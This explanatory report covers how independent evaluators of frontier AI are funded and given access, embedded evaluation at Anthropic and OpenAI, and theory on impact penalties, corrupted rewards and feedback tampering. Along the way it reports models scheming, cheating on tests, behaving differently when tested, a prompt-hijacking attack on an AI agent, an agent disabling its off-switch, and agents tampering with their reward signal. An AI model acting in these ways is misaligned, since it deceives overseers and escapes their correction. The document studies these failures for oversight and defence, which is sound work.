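Donors can pay the auditor instead. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors also fund Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs its own benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, dated October 2026, and another $3.3 million from it earlier that year for computing and a data-centre tracker.

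A year before METR's announcement, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient. The 2026 figures suggest that the shortage has eased for two well-known groups, but they are little evidence about smaller evaluators or those that study everyday harms.

Donors can exert pressure too. They decide which risks get studied, and a donor who worries about AI may welcome an alarming result as much as a developer would a reassuring one. Some donors may also hold shares in AI companies. METR's rule names current employees, but investors and former employees can have just as large a stake in a developer's success.

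Under a levy, developers pay into a common fund and someone else picks the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. A non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society, and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would help to start it. METR's six-month total is larger than the highest estimated contribution from a single company, although its commitments may cover several years.

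Kalkar and colleagues want more distance between payer and evaluator. A law would make companies pay into a fund, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern its administrator. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would judge their competence before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The fund would also set aside money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. These tests are the part of the proposal closest to Gujarat's back-checks.

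Companies can be made to pay for oversight without being allowed to choose who provides it. American public companies fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Voluntary funding is a weaker safeguard of independence. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the Board still relies on the company for further funding.

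A compulsory levy would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy or a friendlier administrator. In Gujarat, researchers could assign firms at random because dozens of certified firms could do much the same job. Few groups can test a leading AI model, so the administrator of a levy would have to match evaluators to tasks, and that discretion would make the administrator worth influencing. Even so, a levy looks better than direct fees. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled money, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

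Governments can also pay for evaluations out of taxes. A developer can't cancel a public agency's budget, but politicians can, and they may want their country's AI companies to do well. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps may make it wise to keep the body that licenses and oversees evaluators outside government. An organisation can also combine public money with other funding. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and has independent committees evaluate its projects.

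The party that pays the auditor can also be different from the one that appoints it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm, and the firm pays whether it or the regulator picks the expert. The inequality suggests that appointment matters more. If the auditor receives its fee whatever it reports, the fee gives it no reason to slant the report, even if the audited company pays.

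### Access, credits, shares and jobs

A developer can withhold access to its models as well as money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to being careful about what they say so that companies will give them access again. Her account is second-hand and she named nobody, but the incentive is easy to see. METR lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023 and labels 19 of them partnerships. The three it did with no company involvement were all of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download. For most leading American models, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to do a thorough assessment.

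The developer often supplies the computing as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR free tokens, which are credits for running their models, and METR describes the free tokens it uses as significant. This dependence doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing unfavourable findings. METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests, even though it evaluated the model in partnership with OpenAI. But outsiders can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out, so the arrangement makes METR look less independent even if its judgement is unaffected.

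Donor funding doesn't solve this problem, and neither would a levy or a public budget with no legal right of access, though levy money could at least buy the credits at the normal price. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. It would then be easier to notice if a developer shut out one critic, and the remaining groups could continue the work. The recent agreements to embed evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI offer much deeper access, so those evaluators would also lose more if the companies shut them out.

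Shares and careers affect individual evaluators under every funding model. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and may own shares they cannot yet sell. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that evaluators must stand aside from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold equity in it. This would exclude some of the people who know the systems best. Kalkar and colleagues also cite research finding that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, which rules about pay or shares can do little to change.

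The hope of a job at the company can influence an evaluator as the hope of next year's contract does, even if nobody makes an offer. A cooling-off period would make evaluators wait, perhaps a year, before joining a company they had evaluated. The wait makes the job less certain and less valuable to them, which lowers k in the inequality. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career in a field already short of qualified people, and the evaluator's employer might have to compensate them for the restriction.

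Copying the Sarbanes-Oxley rule too closely could backfire. That rule disqualifies the audit firm only when the person who moved to the client holds one of its top posts. If an AI rule disqualified a whole evaluation group whenever one of its staff joined a developer, the developer could remove its toughest evaluator by hiring someone from the group. Because so few groups can do the work, restricting the person who moves would be safer.

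## Who audits frontier AI developers now, and on what terms?

Few organisations examine the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems, and most of them work on terms negotiated with the company. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anyone could use. Developers that gave deeper access usually gave it through one-off contracts that the public rarely saw. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, on quite different terms.

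### The organisations that do the checking

METR does the widest range of work. It measures capabilities, as in its time-horizon tests, and examines how companies use and control their own models. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one, once the developers had approved the non-public details in it. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, independently of product releases, so it can also cover models that companies use only internally.

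METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, questions and framing.

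Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models and found several of them capable of scheming when strongly nudged towards a goal, according to its *Scheming research*. In July 2026 Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints (versions saved during training).

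SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews what Anthropic writes about chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes SecureBio's pilot review, published in July 2026, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. SecureBio received the unedited risk report and 110 pages of further material, and over two months Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of helping someone cause a catastrophe with known weapons. For new kinds of weapon, both judged the risk to be low, with considerable uncertainty.

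Commercial firms have begun to do similar work. The consultancy Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it knows something about how organisations use these systems. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work but would prefer pooled or government funding.

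The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and log into websites for its user. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

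Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements for this kind of early access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern inside the institute and elsewhere in the British government.

AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, focuses on audit standards. Without agreed standards, two organisations can both say they have assessed a developer when one has spent months examining the developer's records and the other has run a few tests on a finished model.

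### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They might conclude, for example, that a model's safeguards withstood certain attacks, assuming the company described the model and its safeguards accurately. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best that auditing practice had achieved when they wrote, and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally.

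AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. They could therefore assess how the company makes safety decisions or uses unreleased models, which nobody can learn from testing a single product. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, auditors would leave even fewer of the company's claims unchecked. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

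For the invented customer-service agent, an auditor at the lowest level might take the developer's logs, rescore a sample and confirm the published number of resolved complaints. The finding would hold only if the developer had supplied all the logs. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could also question the engineers and inspect the database from which the logs came. An auditor at the highest level could rule out that the developer had hidden a second database.

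Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible for a frontier developer, and they want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and trials. In the meantime, readers of even a good audit have to accept some risk that the company misled the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues say that a correct audit finding may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers so often change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Periodic reviews would cover slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated monitoring would cover what changes daily. An auditor who leaves after delivering a report can do neither, which is one argument for having evaluators work inside the company.

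### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside testers used to see a model mainly when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before its public release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

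The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already given outsiders a brief look inside OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

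### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

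Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture, meaning their internal design, remain off limits. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with other companies. An accidental leak would be damaging, and the design usually matters little to a risk assessment. Anthropic may approve an exception when the design does matter.

The six also work under binding agreements that separate them from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but limits how much help the six can get from colleagues when they find something puzzling.

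Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Employees may be more candid with an outsider when no manager is listening, but Anthropic's encouragement at least means that staff can approach METR first.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers:

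- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question, Anthropic decides what they need to see, and they must have its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require certain redactions.
- METR, in the third tier, has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

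Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators in the third tier. For now, a reader who learns that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic's models needs to know which tier they were in. For example, METR's 20 October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report appeared five days after the company announced the new access, but METR had done the work under older, more restrictive terms.

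METR agreed in that review that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. But it attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. An evaluator limited to a yes or no on the headline conclusion could have reported agreement and left out both points.

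### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The organisations' tasks differ a good deal, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes.

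Apollo Research has the most clearly described assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will test four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

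For this work, Apollo will receive relevant code and data and results from reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for success), and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

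METR's first assessment will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.

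Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it is hard to call it an audit. A company can benefit greatly from an outside specialist who helps fix its models, but that does not make the specialist another independent judge of whether the models are safe.

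METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the easiest to compare, since each involves six people inside a developer.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
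| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with listed exclusions | Material relevant to the four claims, subject to OpenAI's grounds for withholding |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |

METR can look at most things at Anthropic unless they fall into an excluded category, whereas Apollo can look at OpenAI's material only when it bears on a question the two have agreed on. If METR finds an unexpected problem in an Anthropic training run, it can usually keep investigating. Apollo might first have to show that a problem at OpenAI relates to one of its four agreed questions.

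### Altman's pledge

Critics soon compared OpenAI's terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

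If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for interviews approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore have good reason not to approach Apollo. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that Transluce may speak only to approved researchers and that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team.

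OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would use some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they were the most important for checking key safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally.

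OpenAI's defence is strongest on narrow technical questions. To find out whether training rewarded a model for evading its controls, Apollo needs the rewards, the checkpoints and the model's reasoning much more than Slack messages. Few outsiders have ever had such records. But Slack messages and unsupervised conversations would matter more for finding out whether staff had noticed a problem and been told to ignore it. Someone would have to suspect this already to include it in a list of questions agreed in advance.

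The lack of standards explains why a company might start cautiously, but Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier despite the same lack. An assessor who needs permission to talk to most colleagues does not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he praises OpenAI's choice of partners and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the pledge.

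In September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. By November it had accepted considerably less, calling the pilot an ambitious first step. Accepting may have been sensible, because refusing would have left Apollo with even less to examine. It also shows how little leverage an evaluator has when the developer can choose another evaluator or skip outside testing altogether.

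Anthropic has that leverage too. Both companies choose their evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. Anthropic's broader terms make METR's findings there better informed, but the company could still choose a gentler evaluator next time.

Neither scheme exactly matches one of the four assurance levels. METR's work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, since the six can study the company's practices and rely less on what it chooses to tell them. Apollo and METR will also see a lot of non-public material at OpenAI, but the limits on models, periods and interviews make it harder for them to draw conclusions about the whole company.

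### Promises and legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI both linked their schemes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026 with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's four agreements plausibly satisfy it. If so, the Accord requires less than Altman promised two and a half weeks earlier, and a signatory could comply without giving anyone an employee's access.

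Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The European Commission gained powers to enforce these requirements in August 2026.

The Act does not require outside evaluation, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, generally does. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Few groups can test frontier models, so the second exception could matter a good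 deal. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but can try to show in another way that it has done so.

American states have so far paid considerable attention to the auditors themselves. Connecticut's HB 5222 and California's SB 813 are laws on independent verification organisations, while California's AB 1405 concerns AI auditors more generally. As Rebecca Bauer-Kahan first drafted it in 2025, AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by auditors.

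Rules of this kind can help customers identify competent auditors, but they don't by themselves give auditors access to developers. A licence to check AI systems is of little use if the companies whose systems are worth checking can decline, as Anthropic did with the British institute. Even if the law required developers to submit to audits, it would still have to say whether auditors may read internal messages and question staff in private.

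Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose information, since litigants can usually demand relevant documents from the other side. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. But a lawsuit normally concerns harm that has already happened, and it can take years, whereas an evaluator inside the company may be able to raise a concern while a model is still in training.

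### Effects in ordinary use

Most of these arrangements concern severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Very little of the work measures what AI systems do for or to the people who use them every day. As partial exceptions, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider whether AI systems addict people or help them harm themselves, and the EU's Code covers harmful manipulation.

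METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also measures one kind of impact directly, namely how much AI speeds up the company's own research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An evaluator inside Anthropic is well placed to study this because the people whose work is changing are in the same building.

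An evaluator at a developer's offices is much less well placed to study effects elsewhere. Even if Apollo established that the customer-service agent's underlying model never tried to deceive its developer, the agent might still be closing complaints before anyone had fixed the fault. The evidence would be in the broadband company's phone records and cancellations, and in the accounts of customers who gave up. Some of it might reach the developer as customer data, which Anthropic excludes from METR's access. The exclusion protects people's privacy, but it also keeps the best-informed outside evaluators at any frontier developer from seeing some of the records that would show how its products affect users.

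## Why can an AI system's own account of its effects be wrong?

When outside evaluators can't see what happens to a product's users, the main account of the product's effects may come from the AI system itself. A customer-service agent, for example, may count the complaints it has resolved. An honest count can still be badly wrong. The reasons are clearest in the theory of reinforcement learning, where numerical rewards shape what an AI agent does. Some of that theory starts from the hope that an agent could estimate its own impact and keep it small.

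### Agents that limit their own impact

If a robot earns rewards only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could hardly list everything else it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for disrupting the world. At each step the agent receives

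r − β × d(s; s′).

Here, r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. With a suitable β, the robot takes a few extra steps to spare the vase. A cooking robot still breaks eggs, because it can't earn the large reward for an omelette without breaking them.

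The baseline is like the comparison group in a trial, and a bad choice leads to odd behaviour. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. When they used the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, an agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. They preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

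For d they used relative reachability, which measures how many options the agent has destroyed:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here x stands for each of the world's N possible states in turn, and Σ sums the results. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there eventually and 0 if it can't. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so new options do not cancel out lost ones.

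Suppose the robot can stand in five places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. Before the accident the robot can reach all ten. Afterwards it can't reach the five in which the vase is whole, so d = 5/10 = 0.5.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

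Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and i stands for each auxiliary goal in turn. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect towards goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The vertical bars give the size of the difference regardless of direction, so the penalty is the same for gaining power as for losing it. Otherwise an agent could avoid being shut down without penalty.

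The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R(s, a) is the task reward (a different use of R from the one above), λ sets how cautious the agent should be, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and in their small simulated worlds as few as five were enough. Many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few of them tends to protect the rest.

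### Effects missing from the agent's model

In attainable utility preservation, the agent learns the Q values from its own experience. These values form its internal impact model, which it uses to estimate its effects. If an effect is missing from that model, the agent expects the same future whether or not it acts, so Qᵢ(s, a) equals Qᵢ(s, ∅) and the effect adds nothing to the penalty. The same problem affects relative reachability. If the robot's map doesn't include the vase, it contains only five states. The robot can still reach all of them after the crash, so d is 0.

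The customer-service agent might have an auxiliary goal that customers' connections work next week. Suppose the true value of Q for that goal is 9 if the agent waits for the engineer and 4 if it closes the complaint early. The penalty for early closure should then include |4 − 9| = 5. But the agent learns only from its chats, and customers who give up never appear in them again. It therefore estimates 9 in both cases and computes a penalty of |9 − 9| = 0 for this goal. Raising λ doesn't make the agent more careful about this harm, because λ multiplies a penalty of zero.

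Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent accounts for an effect but penalizes it far too little. Someone will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. In their experiments, each step of delay multiplied the value of reward by γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now has a value of γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is the difference between these values, which is only 1. The version that learned without a model of its world failed this test, and the version that passed looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent places a vase on a moving belt, because the vase breaks only later, and they also solved it by projecting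 the consequences forward.

Turner and colleagues proved that the learned penalty eventually settles on its correct value. Their proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent observes it fully and never stops exploring it. A customer-service agent can't observe whether a customer's connection works after the chat, so more experience of the same kind wouldn't correct its estimate.

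An agent that searches for high-scoring actions will also tend to find the gaps in its own model. If two harmful actions help equally with the task, and the agent can foresee the harm from only one, the penalty favours the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) connects this problem to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in for the true reward but badly on the true reward itself. Earlier theory had shown that no interesting stand-in is completely safe from reward hacking when the agent has a large enough range of possible behaviours. The paper derives a similar result for world models. If the agent can choose only among finitely many behaviours, a safe stand-in for the reward always exists, but the paper finds no matching guarantee for world models.

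Information from outside the model can help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that did favours for one another, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. A penalty for such harm cut the harmful share of the favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents did from 77.5% to 70.5%. In a separate test, an automatic check told the agents about errors their earlier actions had caused downstream. The results suggest that this feedback helped them keep doing favours in safer ways. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but take the scores from separate overseers instead of the agent.

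### The corrupted reward channel

An agent with a good model of the world can still receive a misleading score. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. They also imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward.

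They separate the true reward of a state, Ṙ(s), from the reward the agent observes, R̂(s). A corruption function C connects the two:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

Where nothing is wrong, C returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower it returns the maximum whatever the truth.

Suppose the customer-service agent can settle into either of two states. In state A it keeps each complaint open until the customer confirms the repair. In state B it closes each complaint when the customer pauses. State A is truly worth 1 and reads 1, while state B is truly worth 0 but reads 2 because the software counts closures. The agent doesn't know this, and its data fit another world equally well:

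| | True worth of A | True worth of B | Reading of A, taken in A | Reading of B, taken in B | Reading of B, taken from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's reading is false | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B's reading is true | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that sees only each state's own reading chooses B in both worlds. Staying longer in B doesn't help, because the reading is 2 every time and repeated measurement averages out only random errors.

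Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a state worth 0.9 in one world is worth 0.1 in the other. The corruption also differs, so that both worlds produce the same readings and the agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

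An AI system can be wrong about its effects even when it isn't trying to fool anyone. Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats its readings only as evidence. Even after limiting how many states could be corrupt and making the environment easy to move around in, they could construct sets of worlds in which the agent's average regret approached 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The regret is this high because the agent has no way to learn which readings are false.

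### Readings taken from elsewhere

The underlying problem is that the only evidence about each state comes from that state. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a reading of another state. For example, while the customer-service agent is working in state A, a human reviewer might report on complaints the agent closed in state B. If the reviewer's reading is 0, B's own reading of 2 is false.

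This settles the matter only if the agent knows that readings taken in A are sound. Otherwise it has one reading of 2 and another of 0, and no way to choose between them. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can move between all the states and each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe it from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where its designers have checked the equipment;
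- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one state is corrupt, three vantage points are enough, because at least two will give the correct reading. If two could be corrupt, the agent needs five. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one vantage point for each state, so it meets these conditions only when every state is known to be safe or none can be corrupt.

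An AI system also has to use the extra evidence properly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested language models in this setting and gave them a verified record of how the reward channel had behaved. The models recognised a corrupted channel more easily than they confirmed a sound one. They were also better at stating the right reasoning than at acting on it, a gap that earlier researchers had found in simpler gambling tasks.

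### Approval for an action not taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, applied decoupling to agents that can alter their own feedback. A supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current situation, including its later consequences. In each round the agent picks one action to carry out, a, and separately picks another to ask about, k. It learns only from the score for k. The score it sees is

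δ(s, k) + c,

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's real approval of action k in state s, and c is whatever error the action actually taken has introduced.

Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the displayed score. An ordinary agent receives 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent still tampers half the time, the extra 10 appears in half of its rounds, whichever action it requests a score for. The average score is then 6 for honest work and 5 for tampering, so honest work keeps its true lead of 1 and the agent gradually learns to prefer it.

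Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents gathered apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
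| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the reduction in tampering came from training agents on approval. These agents seek only immediate approval, so they have no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further, but each result is an average of only two training runs.

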